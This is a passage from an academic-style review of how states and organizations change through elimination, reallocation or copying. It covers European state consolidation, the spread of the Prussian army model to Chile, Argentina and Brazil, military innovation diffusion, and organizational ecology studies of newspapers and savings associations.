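Fazal's result on power counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which strong states survive, weak ones die, and whatever made the strong states strong becomes common. It doesn't prove that practices were irrelevant, because a small country can have excellent institutions and still be weak.

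A newer study, Lemke's *How States Die* (2025), defines its subjects more broadly. According to a review by Gleditsch, it includes groups that control territory without international recognition, such as Somaliland. The study found that victory in conflict was not associated with longer survival, though defeat did increase the risk of death, according to the review. But its definition of death includes cases in which a territorial rival replaces the government, which in a firm would be closer to a change of management than to bankruptcy.

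### Did war consolidate Europe?

The best-known argument for elimination is the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory of an earlier period in European history, in which "war made the state, and the state made war". Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) explain the theory in *War Did Make States*. As war became more expensive, it favoured large states, which conquered territory, used the new resources to fight again, and absorbed smaller neighbours. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. War also changed the surviving states, because rulers who needed more money and soldiers began to govern their subjects directly instead of through local lords. In Tilly's theory, war therefore drives elimination, reallocation and within-unit change.

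Scott Abramson tested the external part of this theory with maps of European borders from 1100 to 1790. Cederman and colleagues report that he found that the average size of states, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell and that larger states were more likely to disappear than smaller ones. He attributed the pattern of state formation mainly to economic conditions such as fertile soil and the growth of towns. In his data, the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790.

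Cederman and colleagues used the same borders but a different measure. If $s_i$ is state $i$'s share of Europe's territory, their index of concentration is $\sum_i s_i^2$, the probability that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. Both findings can be correct. For example, a continent could begin with ten states that each hold 10% of the land and later have nine, one with 60% and eight with 5% each.

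| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary average size (% of the land) | 10 | 11.1 |
| Average size on a logarithmic scale (% of the land) | 10 | 6.6 |
| Concentration | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Abramson's measure, the logarithmic average, falls because it counts each of the eight small states as much as the large one. The index of concentration nearly quadruples because it weights states by their land, most of which now belongs to one state. Only one of the ten states has been eliminated, so nearly all of the change comes from states growing or shrinking.

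Cederman and colleagues combined the borders with a list of 346 interstate wars to see whether war caused the real changes. For every pair of states and every five-year period, they calculated how much territory one had gained from the other. They classed a gain as war-related only if the two states had fought on opposite sides of a war during or just before the transfer, so land that a weak state gave up under threat counted as a peaceful gain.

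Prussia grew mostly through war, as did Russia after the mid-sixteenth century. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory by marriage and later conquered huge territories from the Ottomans. France gained slightly more in peace than in war. Across all pairs of states, larger states took more from smaller ones, mainly in wartime, and states that had won territory in war tended to win more.

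Cederman and colleagues' analysis of state death helps explain Abramson's result. War on its own was only weakly associated with state death, and over the whole period larger states were indeed more likely to die. But in wartime small states died far more often than large ones, while in peacetime the opposite was true. Many states ended for reasons unrelated to war, such as the union of two royal houses. They conclude that war drove the expansion of the great powers, but find little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process that works only through conquest and absorption.

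Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma propose an alternative explanation that centers on states that disappeared in peacetime. They argue that monarchs cared more about extending their family lines than about enlarging their states. Once rulers left everything to the eldest son instead of dividing it, marriages and inheritances created ever larger realms. A state that disappears this way may not have lost any contest, because its fate depends on births and deaths in ruling families, which have no obvious connection with good government. Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages sealed peace treaties, so military strength influenced these unions too.

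Hendrik Spruyt accepts that war mattered but thinks Tilly took the Darwinian argument too far. Threatened states often survived by making alliances and bargaining instead of building their own strength. An alliance can keep a state alive even if its army and tax system are worse than its enemies', so survival depends less on a state's own practices.

The advantage of size did not last. In a second set of maps that continues to 2003, Cederman and colleagues found that concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century. It fell after the First World War broke up the multiethnic empires, and was down to 0.17 by the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had collapsed. Europe had last been so fragmented in the early seventeenth century. The possible reasons they give include nationalism and the norm against conquest. The Habsburg and Russian empires had been among the most successful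 conquerors before 1790, but neither managed to impose direct rule on its many peoples, and this failure eventually destroyed both.

### When cities changed rulers

The states that gained territory were not necessarily better, since a large state may simply have had more soldiers. To measure quality separately, *Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) examines what happened to cities that passed from one state to another. It combines population records for about 2,180 cities with an atlas that maps European borders ten times a year from 1000 onward.

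In their data, 209 states held at least one city at some time between 1000 and 1850, but only 41 did so in 1850. The other 168 had died, lost their last city or changed identity. About 40 such states existed at a typical date, so roughly 0.5% exited each year, about the same as the rate implied by Fazal's figures for 1816 to 1945.

The method comes from labour economics. Economists can estimate how much a firm adds to wages by following workers who change employers, and Schönholzer and Weese treated cities as the workers and states as the firms. Their basic equation is

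$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \psi_{J(i,t)} + \beta S_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of city $i$'s population at date $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ stands for the city's lasting advantages, such as a good harbour, and $\gamma_t$ for whatever affected all of Europe at that date. $J(i,t)$ is the state that held the city, and $\psi$ is that state's quality, meaning its effect on the size of its cities. $S_{it}$ is 1 if the city changed hands since the previous date and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures any loss of population from changing hands. The last term covers everything else.

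During the Thirty Years' War, Prague passed from the Habsburgs to Sweden and back within two years. Because the Habsburgs ruled it both before and after, any loss of population reflects the effect of the disruption. Nancy passed from Burgundy to France and stayed French for decades, so the change in its population is also evidence of how well France governed compared with Burgundy.

On average, changing hands temporarily reduced a city's population by about 11%. The loss was 16% if the two states were at war and 9% if they were not. Cities that ended up under a different state also made lasting gains. Judged by the size of its cities, the new state was on average 8.7% better than the old one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 17%. With repeated conquest, the gain from each new ruler shrank but the loss did not, so cities that moved to another state three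 times or more lost more than they gained.

About half of the 8.7% remains when Schönholzer and Weese compare only states of the same period. This half came from better states taking cities from worse ones. They attribute the other half to an improving pool of states, but a note in their appendix reports that average quality rose over time only when states were weighted by the cities or people they held, not when every state counted equally. The typical state in 1800 was therefore no better than the typical state in 1200, but better states held more of Europe, either because they had expanded or because some new states were both good and large. Most of this is reallocation. How much of it involved elimination is unclear, because the estimates do not separate cities whose old state was eliminated from cities whose old state survived the loss.

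The quality estimates also leave out many of the losers. Population figures exist only for every hundred years, or every fifty after 1700, so a state that appeared and vanished between two dates has no measured quality. Depending on the calculation, only 89 to 115 of the 209 states enter the estimates. Some apparent replacements are not real. The atlas ends England when it unites with Scotland and begins a new state called Britain, so London appears to have changed rulers. Cities in Britain and Ireland had by far the largest average gains in state quality, at about 16%. The upward trend remains, however, when Schönholzer and Weese leave out Britain's cities.

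A more serious limitation is that the model cannot show an individual state improving by copying others. It gives each state one fixed quality, $\psi$, for its entire existence, so France would have the same quality in 1200 and 1800 even if it had copied a better tax system from the Dutch in between. Within-unit change in the decomposition is therefore zero by assumption. If all states copied the improvement together, its effect would be absorbed into $\gamma_t$, the term for changes across Europe.

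Schönholzer and Weese also estimated a version in which a state's quality can vary over time. Cities still tended to move to better states, and the increase in quality was slightly larger than before, which answers the worry that fixed effects had created the pattern. But the calculation first removes the average change in city size across Europe, which also removes any improvement that every state copied. They also do not report how much individual states improved during their lifetimes. Their results are good evidence that cities moved toward better states, but they cannot show whether this mattered more than copying.

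Better states were also not certain to win. In this study, a state's quality means how good it is for city growth, and a state can conquer a city without helping it grow. Estimated quality was higher in states with more active parliaments and in those with stronger public finances, which can also pay for armies. But Schönholzer and Weese caution that in ancient Greece, states with seemingly good institutions fell to more powerful ones that were worse for long-run growth.

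### Staying alive and staying on top

Rendall accepts that states die too rarely for survival to be much of a test, and adds that new states have appeared far faster than old ones have been destroyed. Like Waltz, he looks instead at which states become and remain great powers. He therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. A trait spreads when states that have it become great powers, and also when other states copy it. He gives copying more weight than founding colonies, because colonies seldom become great powers.

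This answers the objection about death rates, and it fits the European evidence, in which gains and losses of territory seem to have mattered more than the disappearance of whole states. But it does so by giving up elimination, leaving only reallocation and emulation. Rendall can still call this natural selection, because some traits become more influential through the success of the states that have them. Readers who take the phrase to mean that unfit states die will misunderstand his claim.

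The new definition also changes what the theory predicts, because the policies that keep a state alive can differ from those that make it powerful. Rendall argues that Napoleon and Bismarck each made his country the dominant power in Europe for a time without maximizing its chances of survival. He concludes that competition favours great powers that behave as if they wanted influence more than security. Waltz's original theory held that competition rewards states that look after their security, whereas Rendall's revision predicts that the leading states will take more risks than security requires.

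An obvious objection is that the argument is circular because it calls states fit for being influential. Rendall replies that fitness is a tendency, not a record of results. If a predator happens to catch the faster of two gazelles, the faster one was still fitter. Similarly, the best baseball team is the one with the best chance of winning the most games over a season, even if it loses today.

The reply is sound in principle but difficult to apply to great powers. Europe rarely had more than half a dozen of them at a time and its history happened only once, whereas a baseball season has many games. The results of wars are also not independent, because Cederman and colleagues found that territory won in one war helps a state win more in the next. A single lucky victory can therefore lead to a long series of gains that looks like proof of superior institutions. When they allowed for lasting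 differences between countries, the effect of earlier gains became too small to distinguish from zero in their state-by-state analysis, though it remained strong when they compared pairs of states. These data therefore cannot show how much of a great power's rise came from its lasting qualities and how much from early luck.

Luck matters less for the part of Rendall's argument about copying. A government may copy the Prussian army because Prussia won, whether or not the army caused the victory. The practice then spreads among states that were never in danger of elimination, and counts of eliminated states or lost provinces don't measure that spread.

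## When do states copy their rivals, and what do they copy?

Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and, with its German allies, beat France in 1870–71. It annexed Hanover and a few smaller German states, but Austria and France survived. They and several other powers later copied the Prussian army. They were most impressed by its general staff, a permanent corps of specially trained officers who spent peacetime planning mobilization, railway timetables and campaigns.

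Waltz wrote that Prussia's victories quickly led the major continental powers and Japan to imitate the Prussian staff system. Britain and the United States did not, which he explained by their position outside the immediate arena of competition. His argument therefore also covers which states we should expect not to copy. Later events fit it only partly. The United States created a general staff in 1903 and Britain in 1906, each after a war against a weaker enemy had exposed poor planning. Britain was by then worried about Germany, but the United States had no dangerous neighbour.

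The Prussian model was itself partly a copy, since Prussia borrowed heavily from the French after Napoleon crushed its army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. After 1870, the French borrowed from the Germans in turn. Svartman (2016), in *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense*, notes that France adopted the German staff organization and returned to universal conscription, but did not hire instructors from the country that had just defeated it. He defines military emulation as deliberate imitation that produces a hybrid of the foreign model and the copier's old army.

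### Three armies in South America

The political scientist João Resende-Santos tested Waltz's argument on Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which had no reason to expect a war with Prussia. All three had already modelled their navies on Britain's, and after 1871 they wanted armies like Prussia's. If they copied because they felt threatened, the most threatened should have copied first, but if they were following a European fashion, the order should have depended on wealth and closeness to Europe.

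Chile went first, importing the Prussian system wholesale, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff, as Resende-Santos (2007) describes in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*. It did so even though it won the War of the Pacific (1879–1884) against Peru and Bolivia. According to Andrew Kirkendall's review of the book, quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the Chileans had learned from the war how much their army needed reform. Their territorial gains had also made their neighbours more hostile, and the reforms began before the war was over, amid fears of another war with Argentina.

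Argentina kept its old army for another decade. Resende-Santos (2007) shows in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* that it reformed once Chile's new army had become alarming. The war minister warned in 1896 that nobody could improvise armies any longer, and in 1899 Argentina hired its own German mission, although many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its ties to Chile. Argentina could have afforded to reform earlier, since it was the richest country in Latin America and its economy grew by about 5% a year between 1870 and 1914. Immigration was also making its population and habits more European, so on the fashion account it should have been the first to reform.

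Brazil was the slowest. Its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was, but civilians distrusted the military and the state governments were strong enough to obstruct conscription. Between 1906 and 1912 Brazil sent officers to train in Germany, and some came home eager to reform the army on Prussian lines. They failed to secure a German mission. Even the reformers disagreed about putting Brazilian officers under foreign instructors, and civilian elites preferred French culture.

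After France won the First World War, Brazil hired a French mission in 1919. Officers who had trained in Germany now wrote articles supporting it. The French rewrote the manuals, reorganized the general staff and set up an air arm. They also brought the defensive doctrine their own army had adopted after its heavy losses in the war. It suited Brazil, which had recently settled its borders by diplomacy. In 1942 Brazil switched again, to the United States, when the two countries became wartime allies.

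These countries copied leading military powers rather than the neighbours they feared, as Svartman observes countries on the periphery tend to do. They did not always choose the most recent winner. After losing to Chile, Peru hired French instructors, even though Prussia had beaten France and Chile's own instructors were German. The countries being copied also influenced what was adopted. Svartman thinks France's main aim in Brazil was commercial. Its contract gave French suppliers a monopoly on military advice and equipment, and the head of the mission, General Maurice Gamelin, secured orders for aircraft, field kitchens and cloth for uniforms.

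The order in which the three countries acted supports the threat explanation but does not rule out prestige. Brazilian leaders wanted the French mission both to balance Argentina and to raise Brazil's standing abroad. *Naval arms race between Argentina, Chile and Brazil (1891-1923)* treats the region's warship purchases as a search for prestige, which ended in the 1920s partly because the international mood turned toward disarmament. A neighbour's new battleship is both a danger and a status symbol, and either could prompt a government to order its own. Because all three countries had rivals next door, a better test would add countries that were just as rich and just as exposed to European ideas but faced no threat.

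Brazil's delay shows that a threat may not be enough. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro 2006) argues that vulnerable states have reason either to copy the leading powers or to counter them with something new, and that their choice also depends on how well they can extract resources from their own societies. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol 2022) applies a similar theory to Russia, which tried to transform its military in 1992, 1997 and 2003 but succeeded only with the reform that began in 2008. But a theory that explains prompt copying by threat and slow copying by domestic weakness can fit almost any history unless researchers measure threat and weakness in advance.

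### Who can afford to copy

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) proposes measuring how much money an innovation requires and how far a military must reorganize to use it, for example by retraining its people or taking power away from an established branch. Under what Horowitz calls adoption-capacity theory, an expensive innovation that requires little reorganization favours rich states, while a cheap but disruptive one favours young and flexible organizations. Few will adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive.

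More states have bought aircraft carriers than have learned to fight with them. About fifteen countries have owned one at some time, including Brazil and Argentina, which bought second-hand British ships in the 1950s. Carrier warfare also needs trained air crews, escorts, supply ships and admirals who will build a fleet around aircraft instead of guns. Only Britain, Japan and the United States practised it on a large scale in the Second World War. Thailand has had a small carrier since 1997 but retired its last jump jets in 2006, which left the ship with helicopters. Horowitz found that most navies responded to American carriers without copying them. Some left the competition or sided with the United States, and others bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to sink carriers.

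Nuclear weapons are also very expensive, but Horowitz argues that they demand much less reorganization. A government can spread the cost over many years, and even a crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The cost has fallen as knowledge has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience, which made the bomb attainable for the newer nuclear states. Many other states could have built one but chose an alliance with the United States instead. The number of nuclear states therefore understates how many were capable of building a bomb.

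An established military can even be at a disadvantage. The British battleship *Dreadnought* (1906) was so much better than its predecessors that Britain's large existing fleet lost much of its value. Germany had less to replace, and Horowitz argues that this helped it gain on Britain.

Horowitz ran his statistical test on terrorist groups. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for an established organization to adopt, so he expected older groups to avoid it. Of the 233 groups in his data, 41 had adopted it, mostly newer ones. In their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli dispute what this shows. Horowitz counted a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had dissolved long before, so a group founded in 1983 that lasted one year counted as 23 years old. And 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which may have inspired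 groups that wanted to use suicide attacks from the start.

Gilli and Gilli also object more broadly that the analysis treats every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to do so. They added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting, reasoning that groups facing harder targets have more use for suicide attacks. With this measure included, the effect of a group's age was not statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, whose protection has little to do with how many armoured vehicles the army has. The measure is rough, but the objection applies to states too. Switzerland, for example, lacks aircraft carriers because it has no need for them, not because its organizations are rigid.

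In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that states may be unable to copy their rivals' weapons, which have become so complex that copying them is far harder than it was a century ago. Before the First World War, Germany could match British battleships within a few years, largely with industries it already had. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage. Stolen plans leave out much of what teams learned by making thousands of parts work together, because it was never written down.

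If they are right, latecomers gain less than they once did from skipping the leader's research costs, at least for the most advanced weapons. But difficult copying can still succeed. China's stealth fighter entered service with Russian engines and later received Chinese ones. And as Horowitz's carrier case shows, a rival may not need an equal weapon if it can build a cheaper one that keeps the leader's at a distance, which reduces the benefit the leader gets from its monopoly.

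### Do states copy faster when power is spread out?

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, asked whether countries worldwide adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated among states. Few countries invent much, so most get their new technology from abroad, and established industries often lobby against adopting it. Milner and Solstad argue that governments resist this lobbying when they fear falling behind other states.

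In one formal model, a government may enter a dispute with a country of unknown strength. If one side is much stronger, the weaker backs down. If the two are close in strength, both escalate and either may win. New technology strengthens the government's side. A small gain in strength rarely changes the result when strength varies widely among countries, but it often does when they are closely matched. Governments therefore have more reason to support new technology when power is evenly distributed.

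To measure concentration, Milner and Solstad used each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If $s_i$ is the share of state $i$ and there are $n$ states, the score is

$$\text{concentration} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i s_i^2 - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}$$

The sum is the same index that Cederman and colleagues calculated for European territory. The rest of the formula rescales it so that the score is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of 100 states, the score would be 0.28 if about eleven equal powers held everything, and 0.24 if about fifteen did.

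The technology data cover 20 inventions, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. The outcome is each country's annual growth in units per person. Milner and Solstad stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country that gave up telegrams for telephones would not appear to be going backwards.

When the concentration of power fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in a technology's use rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, which shortens the time it takes for use to double from about 16 years to about 12. The effect was larger than that of a similar change in how democratic a country was, or of a civil or foreign war. It grew by about 20% when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. Countries also responded more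 strongly to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated, which is the study's closest measure of copying.

The main regression has 82,567 observations but less independent evidence than that number implies, because concentration has only one value per year, shared by every country and technology. A worldwide slump in a single year therefore affects thousands of observations, and the published margins of error, which group the data by country and technology, do not account for this. Milner and Solstad also ran the analysis on 188 yearly world averages. The relationship was still clear, but it became about a third weaker when they controlled for the spread of democracy. Controlling for other slow changes over the same two centuries could also weaken it.

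Another worry is that technology affects power. A country that adopts steelmaking early will have a larger share of the world's steel, which is part of the concentration measure. The results held when Milner and Solstad removed steel and energy from the measure, and when they left out each country's own resources. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but adoption did not help predict concentration. This makes it less likely that adoption mainly drives concentration, though a third factor could still drive both. They also suggest that buyers may adopt faster when there are more powerful states, because those states find it harder to agree to withhold technology and more countries are willing to sell.

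Milner and Solstad's historical case is Swedish railways. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding, and private attempts had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the decision to invest soon followed. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The military use of railways was already well known, so the decision reflected greater urgency rather than new knowledge of the technology. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

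The case is good evidence that fear can overcome domestic resistance. It is weaker evidence about the effects of concentration, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. By the study's estimate, a change of that size adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth in use. The war probably mattered more to the Swedes than the distribution of world power.

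### Did early modern war teach anything?

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Jason Sharman challenges the military revolution thesis, which holds that constant fighting forced European states to develop drilled infantry, modern fortresses and the bureaucracies to pay for them, and that these gave Europe its advantage over the rest of the world. He doubts that war before the nineteenth century worked as such theories require.

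Sharman replies that rulers could rarely tell why they had won. A victory might be due to weapons, supplies, allies, disease or luck, and people in every region commonly attributed it to the will of God. Elimination could have removed the less effective kinds of state without anyone understanding why they lost, but very different kinds existed side by side for centuries. The Ottoman, Mughal and Qing empires were among the most powerful states of the period, and Europeans in Asia usually had to defer to local rulers until the Industrial Revolution.

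Europeans also did not conquer with the methods the thesis describes. Massed musketeers protected by pikemen dominated battles in western Europe but almost never fought elsewhere, where European expeditions were tiny. Sharman also argues that opponents who copied European armies often became easier to defeat, while those who used irregular tactics caused more lasting trouble. If so, copying the winner was sometimes bad policy, because an incomplete copy of a European army fought the Europeans in the way that suited them best.

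Critics object that Sharman goes too far. A ruler can believe in divine providence and still buy better cannon, and many did. The Indian state of Mysore also shows that European advantages could be real before the nineteenth century. Its rulers Haidar Ali and Tipu Sultan tried to build a navy to challenge the British, but by the 1790s the East India Company had more revenue than any Indian power, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea. Mysore's rulers understood what made the British dangerous but could not afford to match it. That fits Horowitz's theory better than Sharman's claim that nobody could tell what the lessons were.

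A much longer record also shows that military technology spread widely. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies and related features were present in 373 societies, across 35 regions and almost 10,000 years. Changes in military technology depended on world population, a region's distance from the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and the arrival of iron and horse riding. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made little difference.

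The data track places rather than states, so they cannot show whether one state copied another. A river valley that horsemen conquered and settled would look the same in the data as one where local farmers had learned to ride. Proximity to the Silk Routes is also ambiguous, because merchants and raiders both used the steppe. The study shows that contact mattered, but it was not designed to determine how much of the spread of cavalry came from conquest, copying or local invention, and it cannot do so.

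### Copying to be accepted

States also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with war. Nearly all of them have a flag, a census, a ministry of education and a written constitution. In 1997 the sociologist John Meyer and his co-authors explained this with world-society theory. They argued that if explorers discovered an unknown society on a remote island, it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, official statistics and a seat at the United Nations, whatever its needs. On this view, governments follow a shared model of what a modern state is, and often adopt its formal features without putting them into practice. For example, a country's constitution may guarantee schooling for every child while half its villages have no teachers.

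Alexander Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) separates the two processes that Waltz joined with "or". Wendt calls elimination "natural selection" and uses "cultural selection" for imitation and social learning. The Prussian staff system spread mainly by cultural selection. Wendt thought natural selection had mattered less and less as states came to recognize each other's sovereignty, which is consistent with the low death rates of states since 1945. He added that states copy those they regard as successful, and that their idea of success can change, for example from victory in war to wealth or good standing.

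Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett (2006) distinguished four ways policies spread between countries. Under coercion, a powerful state or lender makes the policy a condition of its help. Under competition, a government follows a rival to avoid losing investors or markets. Under learning, a government sees results abroad and changes its mind about what works. Under the fourth, which they called emulation, a government adopts a policy because respectable countries have it. "Emulation" has a much broader meaning in this report, so the fourth channel is better called copying for legitimacy.

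States often copy for more than one reason. A dangerous neighbour gave Chile a reason to reform (competition), and it chose the Prussian model after seeing Prussia win (learning). Counting adopters cannot separate these motives, because a practice can spread at the same pace whatever the reason for copying it, but other evidence can help.

Which states adopt a practice is one kind of evidence about why states copy. If competition drives copying, states with threatening rivals should adopt first and states without them should lag, as the cases of Chile and Argentina and Waltz's account of Britain and the United States suggest. If legitimacy drives it, adoption should follow ties to international organizations, whether or not states need what they adopt. Martha Finnemore found this pattern in 1993 for government science agencies, which spread after UNESCO began to promote them, even to countries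 with hardly any scientists to coordinate.

How much of a practice a state adopts can also suggest why it copied. A state that expects to fight needs the parts that work, even expensive ones that nobody sees, such as reserve lists and supply depots, while a state that wants to look modern can stop at the visible parts. Chile's import of conscription, officer training and staff organization looks like preparation for war, and Thailand's carrier without jets looks more like a symbol. But incomplete adoption is ambiguous, since a government may have wanted the whole system and run out of money. *Following the Leader*, Kuo's book about how states copy alliance strategies, opens with the Arab League's 1950 collective security pact, which never combined its members' armies into an effective force. The members may have wanted only the appearance of an alliance, or they may have wanted a real one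 but not trusted each other enough to build it.

How a government responds when its model fails is stronger evidence of why it copied. A government that copied to become stronger should drop a model that loses wars, as Brazilian officers stopped modeling their army on Germany's after 1918. But if it copied for respectability, it can keep the model for as long as other countries respect it.

Even these tests can fail when respectability protects a state. Fazal linked diplomatic slights to British invasions, so a nineteenth-century ruler who adopted European law codes and diplomatic manners might have been seeking the great powers' approval to avoid being conquered by them.

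## Do organizations change, or are they replaced?

States rarely die, so elimination can do little to change which kinds of state exist. Firms, newspapers, charities and government agencies die much more often. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that populations of such organizations change mainly because old kinds fail and new kinds replace them. They thought few organizations ever turn from one kind into another.

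Their approach became known as organizational ecology. Its main tenet, as Singh and Lumsden (1990) summarize it in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, is that organizations face strong pressures toward inertia once founded, so a population changes largely through births and deaths. Organizational ecologists call this process "selection", and they use the word for founding as well as failure. In a decomposition, they would expect large terms for entry and exit and a small one for within-unit change.

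### Why reliable organizations find it hard to change

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman treated inertia mostly as an obstacle. Organizations have money tied up in equipment, departments defend their budgets, and managers know little about what lies outside their usual business. In 1984 they added a less obvious argument, that competition itself favours organizations that cannot easily change. It has five steps:

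1. Customers, investors and officials prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did.
2. To be reliable, an organization must reproduce its structure from one day to the next, with the same roles, routines and lines of authority.
3. Organizations get better at this with age, as staff learn their roles and outsiders come to trust them.
4. The habits and ties that make a structure easy to reproduce also make it hard to alter.
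5. Inert organizations therefore survive more often, and death rates fall as organizations grow older.

The argument implies that an organization endangers itself by changing its core, which Hannan and Freeman defined as its stated goals, forms of authority, technology and marketing strategy. Changes outside the core, such as a newspaper's new typeface, don't carry this risk. But a newspaper that becomes a daily after decades as a weekly needs new staff, new deadlines and perhaps new readers, and for a while it is about as unreliable as a newspaper founded that year.

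They treated inertia as relative, so an organization that can change still counts as inert if its surroundings change faster than it can. A firm that needs five years to reorganize is flexible in an industry that changes every thirty years and inert in one that changes every two.

John Child had argued the opposite in 1972, saying that the people who run an organization have real choices, including which markets to serve, how to structure the work and what level of performance to accept. On this view, an organization's surroundings limit its structure but don't determine it, and survivors are often organizations whose managers changed course in time. Some scholars who hold this view concede that change may require a crisis. The sociologist Michel Crozier wrote in 1964 that crisis "provides the only means of making necessary adjustments".

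### Is it dangerous to change?

Early tests did not clearly favor either side. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker (1986) studied voluntary social service organizations in Toronto and concluded that the inertia argument better described what happened after changes to core features, while the adaptation view better described what happened after peripheral changes.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) followed about a thousand Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries. A newspaper's risk of failure jumped after a major change and then declined. They called this "resetting the clock", because a newspaper that changed became as vulnerable as a young one. The risk rose more for older newspapers, which had the most routines to disrupt.

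Barnett and Glenn Carroll distinguished in 1995 between two ways a change can do harm. The content of a change is the difference between the old arrangement and the new one, and the process is the disruption of getting from one to the other. A bakery that installs a better oven may lose its regular customers while it is shut for the work, so the process can do harm even when the content is good. A study that only compares bakeries that changed with bakeries that didn't will mix the two effects. Tracking the risk over time helps separate them. If the risk rises at once and then fades, the process was probably to blame, whereas a bad choice of oven would do lasting damage.

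Later results remained mixed. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) cites a study of American carmakers in which changes requiring a new structure and new routines raised the risk of failure, while changes that built on existing ones did not. Levinthal and Posen also point out that an organization's age, which many studies use to measure its rigidity, partly measures how much money and goodwill it has saved up. Rigidity and these reserves push the risk of failure in opposite directions. Another problem is that organizations do not change at random. If failing newspapers are the most likely to try a new format, then newspapers that change will die more often even if the format does no harm.

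Even conclusive evidence that change is dangerous to organizations would not show that populations change by replacement. Suppose 100 organizations all use an old practice, and 40 of them try to switch to a new one. Over the same period, 10% of those that stay put die, as do 20% of those that try to switch, and newcomers using the new practice replace all the organizations that die. Switching has doubled the risk of death, as ecologists would predict. But 32 organizations have switched and survived, while only 14 newcomers have entered, so more than two-thirds of the new practice's users are converts. The balance between conversion and replacement depends on how many organizations try to change as well as how many die in the attempt, and measuring it requires a study that counts conversions, births and deaths in the same population.

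### Petrol stations and savings associations

Usher and Evans (1996), in *Life and Death Along Gasoline Alley*, wrote that nobody had yet examined in detail how founding, failure and transformation combine to change a population. They studied both individual petrol stations and the companies that owned them. According to a later account of their work, people who opened stations between 1958 and 1988 experimented with offering services besides petrol and oil. The most successful experiments made the station more like a car wash or a convenience store.

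Usher and Evans found different processes among stations and their parent companies. They called the process among stations Darwinian because stations in some formats lasted and others closed. The parent companies saw which formats lasted and deliberately built more stations of that kind. Usher and Evans called this Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought organisms could pass on traits acquired during their lives.

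The split between conversion and replacement therefore depends on the unit counted, as with the company that improves by closing its worst factory. Companies are the right unit for judging whether oil companies were inert, and by that count the study is evidence against strong inertia, at least for a change that a company can make one site at a time.

Savings associations are a cleaner case because most were small, independent organizations. Early American thrifts were mutual clubs whose members pooled their savings and lent them to one another to buy houses. Under the oldest plans, members joined as a group, paid in on a fixed schedule, paid fines if they were late, and had to borrow as well as save. The later Dayton plan let people save without borrowing and pay in when they liked. The guarantee-stock plan added a second class of owner, who bore the extra risk and kept the extra profit.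 A hybrid of these two plans, much more like a bank than the early clubs were, eventually dominated in California.

Heather Haveman and Hayagreeva Rao (1997), in *Structuring a Theory of Moral Sentiments*, attributed the shift to a more mobile and mixed population and to the rise of Progressivism, the American reform movement of the period. They concluded that the shift occurred primarily through selection. Existing thrifts struggled to adopt a plan based on a different idea of what thrift was for, and because thrifts were small, they were easy to open and close.

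*Hybrid Forms and Institutional Change in the Early California Thrift Industry*, a later chapter by Haveman and Rao (2004), gives some of the numbers for 1890 to 1928. They counted 282 foundings and 83 conversions from one plan to another. The number of thrifts rose only from 153 in 1895 to 162 in 1925, so closures and mergers must have offset a large share of the foundings. They separated conversions to a related plan, which shared at least one root with the old plan, from conversions to an unrelated one. They also weighted events by the assets of the thrifts involved. The shares below follow from their counts and yearly averages.

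| Event | Number | Share of events | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded with a hybrid plan | 161 | 44% | 30% |
| Founded with a basic plan | 121 | 33% | 5% |
| Converted to a related plan | 53 | 15% | 60% |
| Converted to an unrelated plan | 30 | 8% | 6% |

A count of organizations strongly supports the ecologists' view that organizations are replaced more often than they change. Of the 195 times a thrift either opened with a hybrid plan or gave up a basic plan for one, 161 were foundings and 34 were conversions.

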